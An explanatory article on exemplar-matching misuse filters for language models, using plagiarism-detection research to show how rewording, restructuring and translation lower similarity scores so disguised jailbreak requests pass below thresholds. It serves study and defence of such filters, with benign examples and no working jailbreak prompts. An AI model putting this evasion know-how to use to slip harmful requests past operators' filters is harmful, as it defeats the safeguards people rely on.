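# Why rewording, translation and restructuring defeat misuse filters that match requests to known examples: evidence from plagiarism detection

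## Filters that match known examples, and their likeness to plagiarism detectors

Companies that run large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, commonly use filters to prevent misuse. A filter checks each request, or prompt, before it reaches the model, and either lets it through or blocks it. Some filters, called exemplar-matching filters, store a collection of known harmful requests, called an exemplar bank, and block any new request that is similar enough to one of them.

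Plagiarism detection software does nearly the same job as an exemplar-matching filter. It compares a suspicious text with earlier texts and has to recognise a copy even after someone has reworded, translated or rearranged it. Since 2009, researchers have used shared test collections to measure how often each of these disguises works. Exemplar-matching filters for language models are only a few years old, so the plagiarism detection figures are a natural source for estimating how often disguised requests will get past them.

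### How an exemplar-matching filter works

The operator first collects examples. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) started with 15,237 unsafe English prompts. They removed duplicates, malformed entries and very short texts, and kept only prompts that at least one of two existing safety models classified as unsafe. This left 13,811 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a model past its safety training.

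The next step is to represent text in a form that a computer can compare. An embedding model converts each stored prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers (1,024 of them in this case), in such a way that texts close in meaning get close lists. When a new request arrives, the same model converts it too. The software then searches the bank for the exemplar nearest to the request and, last, compares that one similarity score with a threshold. With C for the exemplar bank and τ for the threshold, the filter blocks a request x when

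max over all c in C of similarity(x, c) ≥ τ.

Only the best match counts. A request that closely resembles one exemplar fails the test however little it resembles the other 13,810.

For example, a public library runs a chatbot and does not want it to do pupils' homework, so its filter's bank includes the exemplar "Write my book report on Treasure Island." A pupil types "Can you do my Treasure Island book report?" If the similarity is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.75 (both numbers are invented), the filter blocks the request. A question about opening hours might score 0.2 and go through. A request for "500 words on Jim Hawkins and Long John Silver by tomorrow" is harder to catch, because it seeks the same thing but shares almost no words with the exemplar. Whether the filter blocks it depends on how close the embedding model places the two sentences.

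Products use the examples in different ways. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard*, a filter for the gateways through which companies route their AI traffic, compares each prompt with a list of denied phrases. It also accepts a list of allowed phrases and blocks any prompt that resembles none of those. Other designs, such as *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026), store harmless examples beside harmful ones and classify each prompt by a vote among the few examples nearest to it. The idea goes back at least to Rebuff, an open-source prototype that kept embeddings of past attacks to recognise similar ones later. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, reported growing adoption in industry, which they attributed to the method's resemblance to tools that security staff already knew.

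### Keyword lists, trained classifiers and detectors of AI text

Three other kinds of text filter are easy to confuse with exemplar matching. Microsoft sells two of them in the same product as an exemplar matcher. According to Microsoft's *Custom categories*, a customer can set up a blocklist, train a classifier, or use the exemplar matcher, a "rapid" option that searches embeddings to match new content to samples.

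A blocklist, or keyword list, matches exact text. If the library puts "homework" on its list, the filter blocks a parent who asks when the homework club meets, but lets through a pupil who asks for 500 words on Jim Hawkins without using the word.

A trained classifier also starts from examples but does not keep them. Training adjusts a model's internal weights until its output separates harmful samples from harmless ones, and the classifier then uses only those weights to judge new requests. Microsoft's version needs at least 50 positive samples and can take several hours to train. A classifier can flag a request that resembles no single training example, but nobody can trace that decision to a particular example, whereas an exemplar-matching filter can always display the stored request that triggered the block. In practice the two methods overlap. Microsoft's rapid option adds a "lightweight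 classifier" to its embedding search, and many classifiers take embeddings as their input.

A detector of AI-written text estimates whether a machine produced a passage, not whether the passage copies something or asks for something harmful. People confuse these questions because language models are now the handiest tool for disguising a text. To guard against this confusion, the organisers of PAN, a workshop series that sets shared tests for text-analysis software, included document pairs with paragraphs that a language model had rephrased without taking anything from the supposed source. These make up 18,939 of the 78,038 pairs described in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), and software that flags them has raised a false alarm. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task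 at PAN 2026* that researchers now legitimately use such models to polish their prose, so machine authorship does not prove misconduct. Nor does it show whether a request is harmful, since someone may ask a chatbot to tidy up an innocent question or type a harmful one by hand.

### Why operators use it

The main attraction is that an operator can change the filter by changing the list. According to Ronchetti (2026), *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, most filters in production are instead separate language models, typically with 7 to 12 billion parameters, that developers have trained further on labelled safety data. Running one delays every request, and a change of policy means collecting new data and training again. With an exemplar bank, an operator who learns of a new kind of misuse can add an example and have the filter matching against it minutes later. An older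 Microsoft page, *Custom categories (rapid)*, states that the rapid option needs no training step and allows up to 1,000 samples for each incident.

Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026), a summary by the security company that helped develop that filter, reports that building a bank of 100 examples took 7.95 seconds and a bank of 13,854 took 6.89 minutes, while fine-tuning the same underlying model took 6.97 hours. These are a vendor's figures for its own method, but the gap is so wide that some exaggeration would hardly matter. Similarity checks also take little computation to run. The developers of LMQL, a programming language for working with language models, recommend them partly because this is true even on a machine without a graphics processor.

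Filters that use embeddings to match requests to known attacks have a good reputation for coping with changes of wording. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) say that simple paraphrase and synonyms defeat keyword filters, but that embedding matching catches paraphrased and structurally modified attacks, works "language-agnostically" and misses few variations of known attacks. Those claims cover rewording, restructuring and translation. The paper also lists weaknesses, including novel attacks that are unlike any stored example and attackers who deliberately write to minimise similarity, but it presents the strengths as general properties of the method. Its experiments compared whole defences on a set of elaborate prompts and did not measure the effect of each disguise separately, which plagiarism researchers have done.

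### What plagiarism detectors do

*An Evaluation Framework for Plagiarism Detection* (Potthast, Stein and colleagues, 2010) contains the field's working definitions. A plagiarism case pairs a passage in a suspicious document with the original passage in a source document. A detection pairs a suspect passage with an alleged source passage. It counts as correct if it has the right source document and at least partly overlaps the true passages in both documents.

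The work falls into two stages, which PAN has often tested separately. Source retrieval means finding, in a large collection, the documents from which a suspicious text was taken. Text alignment starts from one suspicious document and one source and marks which passages correspond. The correspondence need not be one to one. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of PAN 2026*, distinguish merging, where one plagiarised paragraph draws on several source paragraphs, from expanding, where one source paragraph turns into several. (There is also intrinsic detection, which has no source collection and looks for breaks in an author's style. It has no counterpart in exemplar matching.)

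Reused text ranges from verbatim copies, which any detector finds, to text that shares only ideas with its source. Potthast and colleagues give two human rewrites of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." One rewriter kept most of the vocabulary but changed the structure: "Dogs are lazy which is why brown foxes quickly jump over them." Another kept the structure but replaced every word except "over": "A fast auburn vulpine hops over an idle canine." Translation replaces all the words except names and numbers. In the most extreme case, the plagiarist takes only an idea or a line of argument and writes every sentence afresh. Changes that keep the content and hide its origin are called obfuscation.

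The test collection that Potthast and colleagues built, with 68,558 plagiarism cases, covers much of this range. Verbatim copies make up 40% of the cases. Software scrambled the text and substituted words in another 40%, half of them lightly and half heavily. Paid human rewriters produced 6%, and 14% are translations into English from German or Spanish. The team manufactured its cases because collections of real ones over-represent plagiarism that is easy to catch. Misuse filters' logs of blocked requests probably have the same bias, since they leave out the disguised requests that got through.

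The parts of the two problems line up as follows.

| Plagiarism detection | Exemplar-matching filter |
|---|---|
| Collection of possible sources | Exemplar bank |
| Source document | Exemplar |
| Suspicious document | Request |
| Disguised reuse | Disguised request |
| Source retrieval | Search for the nearest exemplar |

Text alignment has only a loose equivalent in misuse filters, because a filter has to classify a request but need not mark the matching passages. The most obvious limit of the comparison is that a plagiarised passage always has a source, while a harmful request may not be based on any existing example.

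### PAN

Most of the measurements come from PAN, which began in 2007 and has organised 82 shared tasks by Bevendorff and colleagues' count. In a shared task, the organisers publish a problem with practice data, then score every team's software on the same test data. Plagiarism detection badly needed this kind of comparison. When Potthast and colleagues surveyed the literature, 80% of the evaluations on text used a homemade collection and 46% did not compare their method with any other. PAN ran its main plagiarism tasks from 2009 to 2015, then turned mostly to authorship. It returned to plagiarism because of language models. For the 2025 task, Greiner-Petter and colleagues had three models rewrite paragraphs from one scientific article and insert them into another, and asked teams to align the passages. The organisers later judged this set-up unrealistic and rather easy. In 2026, language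 models wrote whole new papers out of several existing ones, and teams had to find the originals among 100,000 articles. Six teams sent in 26 submissions.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Both fields often use the same four measures, which can be defined using the example of the library's chatbot. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests in a week, of which 50 ask for homework and 950 do not. The filter blocks 59 requests, 40 of which ask for homework.

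Recall is the share of true cases that the filter finds, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The miss rate is the remainder, 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks, 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of blocked requests that are true cases, 40 of 59, or 68%. Papers on filters often use "true positive rate" for recall, "false negative rate" for miss rate and "false positive rate" for false alarm rate.

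Precision depends on how common the true cases are. If the library receives 10,000 requests, including the same 50 homework requests, the same filter still catches 40 of them. But it also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,950 harmless requests, which is 199 false alarms, so precision falls to 17%. This matters when reading PAN's figures, because plagiarism is far more common in a test collection than harmful requests are likely to be in ordinary traffic. Half of the suspicious documents in the 2010 collection contained plagiarism.

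Plagiarism researchers usually count characters where filter researchers count requests. Suppose a detector finds the whole of a long case of 9,000 characters and none of a short case of 1,000. If the evaluator pools all characters (micro-averaging), recall is 90%. If the evaluator takes recall for each case and averages the two (macro-averaging), it is 50%. PAN also penalises a detector that reports one case in several fragments. Granularity is the average number of detections for each case found, and the combined score, plagdet, is

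plagdet = F₁ / log₂(1 + granularity),

where F₁ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. One detection per case leaves F₁ unchanged, and three per case halve it. A misuse filter has no use for granularity, so recall is the figure to carry across.

Two filters with similar F₁ scores can differ in how many jailbreaks they miss and how many harmless prompts they block, which matters to an operator. Galinkin and Sablotny tested a plain nearest-example lookup and a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the same set of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The lookup missed 12% of the jailbreaks and flagged 3.1% of the harmless prompts, while the forest missed 22% and flagged 0.9%. Their F₁ scores were close, at 0.79 for the lookup and 0.83 for the forest. The two used different embedding models, so the test doesn't compare the methods alone. For every 10,000 harmless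 requests, the lookup would block about 313 and the forest about 92, but the forest would let through nearly twice as many jailbreaks.

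## How similarity is computed and where the threshold is set

A disguised request evades the filter when its highest similarity score against any known example falls below the threshold. How much rewording lowers the score depends on the similarity measure. Filters and plagiarism detectors share a few measures, each of which ignores some aspect of the text.

### Shared runs of words

The simplest measure counts the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that two texts have in common. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997), gave the usual definitions in work on finding near-identical web pages. If S(A) is the set of n-grams in text A, then

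resemblance of A and B = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|

containment of A in B = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A)|.

Resemblance, better known as Jaccard overlap, divides the number of n-grams two texts share by the number that appear in either. The containment of text A in text B divides the shared number by the number of n-grams in A, so it measures how much of A appears in B. The choice matters when one text is much longer than the other. The library's exemplar "Write my book report on Treasure Island" has five 3-grams. If a pupil pastes it into a message with 100 different 3-grams, including those five, the resemblance is 5%, but the containment of the exemplar in the message is 100%.

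*Beyond Representational Similarity* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example of rewording, in which "The committee approved the budget after a short debate" becomes "After a brief debate, the committee passed the budget." Without capitals and punctuation, each sentence has nine words and therefore seven 3-grams.

| Original | Rewording |
|---|---|
| the committee approved | after a brief |
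| committee approved the | a brief debate |
| approved the budget | brief debate the |
| the budget after | debate the committee |
| budget after a | the committee passed |
| after a short | committee passed the |
| a short debate | passed the budget |

No 3-gram appears in both columns, so the Jaccard overlap is 0/14. By this measure, the two sentences are as different as two on unrelated subjects. Shorter runs capture more of the similarity, as the sentences share 3 of 13 distinct two-word runs (0.23) and 6 of 10 distinct words (0.6).

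The rewriter only swapped the clauses and replaced two words with synonyms. Replacing just "approved" with "passed" would break three of the seven 3-grams, because the word belongs to three of them. The two sentences would then share four of ten distinct 3-grams, so changing one word in nine would cut the overlap from 1 to 0.4. As Broder pointed out, a larger n makes the measure more sensitive to small alterations, while a smaller n makes it insensitive to word order. With n = 1, any reordering of the same words scores 100%.

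Thresholds therefore have to change with n. Stanford NLP's online textbook gives four words as a typical run length for finding near-duplicate web pages. For the 2014 PAN competition, Potthast, Hagen and colleagues treated two web pages as near-duplicates if their Jaccard overlap was above 0.8 for 3-grams, above 0.5 for 5-grams and above zero for 8-grams (*Overview of the 6th International Competition on Plagiarism Detection*, 2014).

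Fingerprints make large collections faster to compare and reduce storage. The software converts each n-gram into a short number, uses the same random rule for every document to choose which numbers to keep, and compares the numbers kept. Broder judged 100 numbers per document reasonable and 200 more than enough, and used the method to group over 30 million web pages. Fingerprints don't make the comparison more tolerant of rewording, because "a short debate" and "a brief debate" get unrelated numbers.

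### Rare words count for more

N-gram overlap gives "after a" the same weight as "Treasure Island". TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects this by weighting each word t in a document d:

weight(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / df(t)).

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, N is the number of documents in the collection, and df is the number of documents that contain the word. A word found in every document gets a weight of zero, because log 1 is zero. In the 2014 competition, one team searched for sources with the ten highest-weighted words from every 50 lines of the suspicious text, and another used the top six words from the whole document.

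BM25, a standard formula in search engines, refines the same idea. The version in Guo and colleagues scores a source S against a suspicious text P by adding up, over the different words t in P,

q(t) × log(1 + (N − df(t) + 0.5) / (df(t) + 0.5)) × f(t)(k + 1) / (f(t) + k(1 − b + b × length of S / average length)),

where q(t) and f(t) are the word's counts in P and in S, k is 1.2 and b is 0.75. The logarithm rewards rarity. In a collection of 100,000 documents, a word that occurs in ten of them gets about 9.2 and a word that occurs in half of them gets 0.7. The last factor limits the effect of repetition. In a source of average length it is 1 for a word that occurs once, about 1.4 for two occurrences, and never more than 2.2. It also lowers the score of long sources, which contain more words by chance.

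Both formulas ignore word order, so swapping the clauses of the committee sentence doesn't change its score. "Committee", "budget" and "debate" still match, but "approved" and "passed" count as different words, as do "short" and "brief". Replacing the distinctive words removes most of the score. The formulas also don't distinguish a request's subject from its purpose. "Do you have Treasure Island as an audiobook?" shares the rarest words of the library's exemplar, although it isn't a request for help with homework.

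### Sentence embeddings

To compare two embeddings u and v, most software uses cosine similarity:

cosine(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (√(u₁² + u₂² + …) × √(v₁² + v₂² + …)).

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, treated as arrows. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is 1, because the arrows point the same way and the measure ignores their lengths.

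An embedding model can give the two committee sentences similar embeddings even though they share no 3-gram. Developers commonly train these models on many paired texts, such as a question and its duplicate. Training adjusts the model until paired texts have high cosine similarity and unrelated texts have low cosine similarity. "Approved" and "passed" both occur near budgets, bills and votes, so the trained model produces similar numbers for sentences that contain either word. It also processes each sentence as a whole, so it can represent "passed the budget" differently from "passed the salt". Clause order has little influence on the result because many of the paired texts order their clauses differently.

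An embedding loses detail because it compresses a text into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, which tend to preserve the subject and the gist. Ronchetti measured this loss using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The AUROC was around 0.8 for separating safe from unsafe prompts of more than 256 tokens (words or parts of words). It was between 0.46 and 0.56 for separating answers that agreed with a source passage from answers that contradicted it, even when the inputs were short enough for the embedding model to process whole. A right and a wrong answer about the same passage have nearly the same subject and vocabulary, so their embeddings are nearly the same.

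Misuse filters often have to make distinctions of this kind. A pupil who asks "How do I write a book report on Treasure Island?" wants to learn, and the library would be glad to help, but the question's embedding is probably close to that of "Write my book report on Treasure Island."

### kNNGuard: a vote among a model's internal activations

A filter can instead compare the language model's hidden activations, which are the lists of numbers the model produces for each token at each of its layers. The last token's list can draw on everything before it, so it can represent the whole prompt, as an embedding does. kNNGuard, which Abdelfattah and colleagues published in July 2026, searches for nearest neighbours among these lists. Ronchetti sets out the calculation in full.

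The operator collects 50 allowed prompts and 50 rejected ones. Before each prompt, the software adds an instruction telling an unmodified language model to classify allowed prompts as on-topic and rejected ones as off-topic. It runs the combined text through the model and stores the last token's activations at nine evenly spaced layers in a bank. It then standardises each number by subtracting the bank's average and dividing by the bank's standard deviation, so that numbers with a wide range do not dominate.

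A new request goes through the same steps. At each layer, the software computes its cosine distance d (one minus cosine similarity) from all 100 stored prompts and keeps the 13 nearest. These neighbours vote, with y = 1 for a rejected prompt and y = 0 for an allowed one, and a closer neighbour has more weight:

layer score = Σ(yᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ(1 / dᵢ).

Suppose six of the 13 are rejected prompts at distance 0.4 and seven are allowed prompts at distance 0.7. The rejected ones contribute 6/0.4 = 15 and the allowed ones 7/0.7 = 10, so the score is 15/25 = 0.6. The rejected prompts have more total weight, even though there are fewer of them, because they are closer.

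Some layers separate rejected from allowed activations better than others, so the software gives them more weight. It measures each layer's separation by the Fisher ratio J, which is the squared distance between the average activations of the two classes divided by the spread within the classes. The layer's weight is exp(J) divided by the sum of exp(J) over all nine layers, and the activation score is the weighted average of the layer scores. With only two layers, ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 would give weights of 0.27 and 0.73.

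In parallel, a small embedding model converts the request and the stored prompts into vectors, this time without the instruction, and the 13 nearest neighbours vote in the same way to give an embedding score. The software then combines the activation and embedding scores based on their confidence, which is each score's distance from 0.5. If the two confidences differ by more than 0.1, it uses only the more confident score. For example, an activation score of 0.60 and an embedding score of 0.85 have confidences of 0.10 and 0.35, so the result is 0.85. Otherwise, it averages the two scores, weighted by confidence. If the embedding score were 0.35 instead, its confidence would be 0.15 and the result would be 0.45. Finally, the software compares the result with a threshold.

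A single close example is enough to block a request in a plain nearest-example filter, but in kNNGuard it must outweigh the request's other neighbours. Suppose a bank contains one example of a new kind of misuse, and the other 12 neighbours of a request are allowed prompts at distance 0.7, about the average that Ronchetti measured for short inputs on one benchmark. A near-verbatim copy of the misuse example, at distance 0.01, gets a layer score of 0.85. A disguised version at distance 0.5 gets 0.10, although the misuse example is still its nearest neighbour. An operator who wants to catch rewordings of a new attack therefore has to add several versions of it.

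The score also depends only on the ratios between distances. If a request lies twice as far from all 13 neighbours, every weight halves and the score stays the same. A plain filter lets through a request that resembles nothing in its bank, whereas kNNGuard classifies it by the nearest stored prompts, however far away they are. It can therefore block unfamiliar requests, both harmful and harmless.

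Abdelfattah and colleagues report an average F₁ of 87.4% across six kinds of task, the highest among the filters they compared, at about 47 milliseconds per prompt. The false alarm and miss rates totaled 26.3% on average. F₁ varied widely by task. It was between 95.3% and 99.3% on the three tasks that ask whether a prompt or output is about a given subject, such as coding or medicine. If the overall figure is a plain average, the other three tasks (general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection) averaged about 77%. Ronchetti found a similar weakness in separate tests on short safety prompts, where the fused score had an AUROC of 0.81 with one language model and 0.75 with another, and lower on long inputs.

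### The Latent Prototype Moderator: distance to an average

kNNGuard keeps its examples. Another method reduces them to averages. It grew out of an experiment by Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but*, who trained a small classifier on the last token's activations in the language model Mistral 7B. The classifier flagged 87% of the unsafe prompts in a test set and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary exam questions. Llama Guard, a separate safety model, had a similar false alarm rate but caught only 56%.

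Later that year, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand the Safety of Their Inputs?*, dropped the trained classifier in favour of the Latent Prototype Moderator. This method averages the activations of the safe examples into one prototype and those of the unsafe examples into another, then measures how far a new prompt lies from each. It uses the Mahalanobis distance,

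distance(h, μ) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where h is the prompt's list of activations, μ is the prototype, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Dividing by Σ puts differences in proportion. If one activation typically varies by 10 and another by 1, a difference of 5 is unremarkable in the first and very large in the second. Ordinary straight-line distance would count them equally. In a later version that combines several layers, Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested how much this matters. With the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, F₁ was 77.2% with straight-line distance and 86.3% with Mahalanobis distance. Adding other layers raised it to 88.3%.

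Averaging suits a broad category such as "unsafe" and needs little data; Chrabąszcz and colleagues got competitive results from 1,000 examples. It is much less suited to blocking a new attack quickly. Adding one example to a class of 1,000 moves the average only about a thousandth of the way towards that example, so even an exact copy of it may still get through. And if the unsafe examples form several separate groups, their average can lie far from every group.

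Activations also carry information that has nothing to do with harm. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of prompts from 18 datasets. The AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it. Another classifier identified a prompt's source dataset from its activations with 89% accuracy. Fomin used trained classifiers rather than nearest-neighbour votes, but the activations are of the same kind. A bank whose harmful examples all come from one dataset may therefore match new requests partly on their format.

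### Does knowing the source make the text easier to predict?

All the measures so far compare texts for similarity. Guo and colleagues instead propose measuring how much one text helps a language model predict the other. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and in information theory an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a model has processed the words "After a brief debate, the committee passed the" and gives "budget" a probability of 1/16. Encoding that word then takes four bits. With the original sentence placed in front, the probability might rise to 1/2, and encoding the word would take one bit, three fewer than before.

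The description-length gain adds up these savings over the whole suspicious text P, with tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, for a candidate source S:

L(P) = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

L(P | S) = −Σ log p(wₜ | S, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

gain = L(P) − L(P | S).

Guo and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. They average the gain over all tokens, or over only the tokens with the largest gains, since a copied passage may be a small part of a document. Unlike cosine similarity, the gain generally changes if P and S are swapped.

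To check that the gain comes from the source itself, the team took 300 pairs of documents from PAN 2025 and replaced varying portions of the relevant source text with unrelated news. As the share of source text kept rose from none to all, the gain rose by 0.16 to 0.17 nats per token on plagiarised passages, depending on the language model, and by less than 0.02 on newly written ones.

The main test used 6,791 pairs of scientific documents derived from the same collection, and 70% of the pairs contained plagiarism. The gain was measured using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the average over all tokens.

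| Measure | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram overlap | 96% | 39% | 85% | 0.85 |
| BM25 | 95% | 76% | 75% | 0.71 |
| Embedding cosine | 95% | 66% | 77% | 0.79 |
| Description-length gain | 97% | 20% | 92% | 0.94 |

The embeddings did poorly partly because the team took a threshold from a procedure that compared paragraphs and applied it to averages over whole documents. But the embeddings also have a lower AUROC than plain n-gram overlap, and AUROC does not depend on a threshold. An average over a long paper mostly reflects its subject, so two papers on the same subject look alike whether or not one was copied from the other.

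The gain also has this problem. On 1,600 pairs of news articles about the same event, the average gain flagged 63%, against 71% for BM25 and 32% for overlap of four-word runs, though nobody had checked whether some of the articles were copied from each other. A classifier that used the mean gain, the median gain and the share of tokens with a positive gain flagged only two pairs (0.125%). But it may have learned in part to tell science from news, because every plagiarised pair in its training data consisted of scientific documents, while 80% of the other pairs were news articles like those in the test. The same kind of classifier built on four-word runs still flagged 30%, which suggests that the gain also contributed to the low figure.

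The gain also worked well for ranking possible sources. Guo and colleagues used it to reorder shortlists of 1,000 candidates in PAN 2026's task of finding the originals of 200 documents. They scored the shortlists on a standard measure of how close to the top the true sources rank, where 1 is perfect. Reordering raised one shortlist's score from 0.69 to 0.81, and raised the score of one that started out better from 0.77 to 0.83.

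The method could help a misuse filter with the library's hardest case, the request for "500 words on Jim Hawkins and Long John Silver by tomorrow". A model that has just processed "Write my book report on Treasure Island" would assign both names a much higher probability. However, it would also assign them a higher probability in an innocent question about the plot. The method also takes a lot of computation, because every candidate exemplar needs its own pass through a language model. A bank the size of Alanova and colleagues' would require 13,811 passes for each request, unless a search that takes less computation first produced a shortlist. Guo and colleagues tested the method mainly on English scientific documents, which are far longer than most requests and so provide many more tokens as evidence.

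### Choosing the threshold

Whichever similarity measure a filter uses, it has to convert the score into a yes-or-no decision. Broder observed in *Identifying and Filtering Near-Duplicate Documents* that a search engine only has to determine whether the resemblance of two pages exceeds a threshold, not its exact value. The right threshold depends on the measure and even on the particular model. The baseline software for PAN 2025 used cosine thresholds of 0.727, 0.697 and 0.596 for three embedding models. A similarity of 0.65 would count as a match only with the third, so an operator who changes the embedding model has to set the threshold again.

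Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false alarms. The filter still blocks every request it blocked before, and it also blocks requests with slightly lower scores, both harmful and harmless. Suppose the library lowers its threshold from 0.75 to 0.65. At 0.75, the filter caught 40 of the 50 homework requests and blocked 19 of the 950 others. At 0.65, it might catch 46 and block 76. Recall would rise from 80% to 92% and the false alarm rate from 2% to 8%, while precision would fall from 68% to 38%.

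The 2014 source-retrieval results show a similar trade-off between recall and precision. Potthast and colleagues reported that the software with the highest recall found 59% of the sources, but it downloaded over 5,000 web pages for each suspicious document and had a precision of 1%. The next version of that software downloaded about 207 pages per document, with precision up to 8% and recall down to 48%. Potthast and colleagues argued that recall matters more at this stage, because a later step can discard wrong candidates but cannot recover a source that the search missed. A filter that blocks requests has no later step, so each false alarm blocks a legitimate request.

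### When harmful requests are rare

The library's filter lost precision when homework requests made up a smaller share of its traffic, and serious misuse may be far rarer than homework. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has a recall of 83% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The filter blocks 83 of the harmful requests and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 0.8%, meaning that fewer than one in 120 blocked requests is harmful.

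In general, with r for recall, f for the false alarm rate and b for the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate),

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Better recall barely raises precision when b is so small. If the filter caught all 100 harmful requests, precision would still be only 1%. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.008%, or one harmless request in 12,000. Yet 1% is already good by the standards of published tests. Chrabąszcz and colleagues measured about that rate on exam questions, which look very little like jailbreaks. Galinkin and Sablotny's nearest-example lookup flagged harmless prompts at three times that rate.

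Common methods of choosing a threshold take no account of this. The procedure for the PAN 2025 baseline picked the threshold that maximised the share of plagiarised pairs above it plus the share of other pairs below it. Under this rule, a gain of one percentage point in recall offsets a rise of one percentage point in false alarms. The chatbot's operator should therefore accept a lower threshold that raised recall from 83% to 90% and false alarms from 1% to 3%, even though it would catch only seven more harmful requests and block about 20,000 more harmless ones. Maximising F₁ on a test collection has a related fault, because the best threshold depends on how common the true cases are in that collection. Guo and colleagues set their thresholds for n-gram overlap and BM25 this way on pairs of which 70% were plagiarised, which helps to explain why those measures had such high false alarm rates.

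When harmful requests are a small share of the total, the operator is therefore under pressure to set the threshold high. Disguised copies of an exemplar score lower than verbatim copies, so they are the first to get through as the threshold rises. Verbatim copies score close to 1 and remain blocked at almost any setting.

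## Rewording: the same content in other words

A paraphrase expresses the same content in different words. In *Plagiarism Meets Paraphrasing*, Barrón-Cedeño, Vila and colleagues (2013) count two texts as paraphrases if they share the same core meaning, which covers much more than swapping synonyms. One of their example pairs is "I've got a hunch that we're not through with that game yet" and "I'm guessing we won't be done for some time."

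They sorted paraphrases into 20 types by the linguistic change behind each one. Three types alter the form of a word, five replace words or respell them, five rearrange the syntax of a sentence, and four concern discourse, such as punctuation or direct speech. Another type expresses the same meaning in different words that can't be matched one to one. Of the remaining two, one covers changes of order and the other covers additions or deletions. The table gives an example from each group and the group's share of all the changes the team counted in a set of human rewritings.

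| Change | Original | Rewording | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of a word | "all differing from each other" | "many different things" | 6% |
| Word or phrase replaced by one of similar meaning | "a teaspoonful of vanilla" | "very little vanilla" | 46% |
| Other changes to words | "failed in both enterprises" | "did not succeed in either case" | 11% |
| Syntax | "the guide drew our attention to" | "attention was drawn by our guide to" | 8% |
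| Discourse | "'She is mine,' said the Great Spirit" | "The Great Spirit said that she is hers" | 7% |
| Recast meaning | "The scenery was altogether more tropical" | "which added to the tropical appearance" | 3% |
| Order | "First we came to the tall palm trees" | "We got to some rather biggish palm trees first" | 5% |
| Addition or deletion | "One day she took" | "she took" | 13% |

BM25 scores texts by the words they share, so changing the word order has no effect and swapping in a synonym removes only one match. But when the same idea is put in mostly different words, few matches remain. The two phrases about tropical scenery share only "the" and "tropical", so only a measure that represents meaning, such as an embedding, has much chance of placing them close together.

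### How people reword, and what detectors miss

The shares come from P4P (Paraphrase for Plagiarism), a collection that Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues built from the human rewritings in PAN's 2010 test collection. They took the 847 cases of 50 words or fewer, and linguists marked each change. Each pair of original and rewritten passages has about 13 changes on average, six of which replace a word or phrase with one of similar meaning. The original passages average 248 characters, or roughly 45 words, so the rewriters changed something every three or four words, and few runs of five words can have stayed the same.

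Word swaps are also common in real cases, not just among paid rewriters, who may favour such easy changes when they are in a hurry. In a sample of plagiarism that people had reported online, word replacements made up 36% of the changes and additions or deletions 23%. In a sample of reused news text, the figures were 27% and 29%.

The team then looked at how well the detectors in PAN's 2010 competition had done on these passages. The table gives recall, averaged over cases, for five of the detectors.

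| Detector's developers | Whole 2010 collection | All human rewriting | Human rewriting, 50 words or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasprzak and Brandejs | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Muhr and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Grozea and Popescu | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Nawab and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Costa-jussà and colleagues | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Kasprzak and Brandejs had the best F₁ score on the whole collection, 40% of which is verbatim copying. Their software looked for shared runs of five words, and it lost about three-quarters of its recall on human rewriting. The software by Costa-jussà and colleagues lost much less. It removed common words, reduced the others to their stems and compared them one at a time, so one synonym could spoil only one match. But it also flagged far more text that nobody had copied, and its precision on the whole collection was 0.18, against 0.94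 for Kasprzak and Brandejs.

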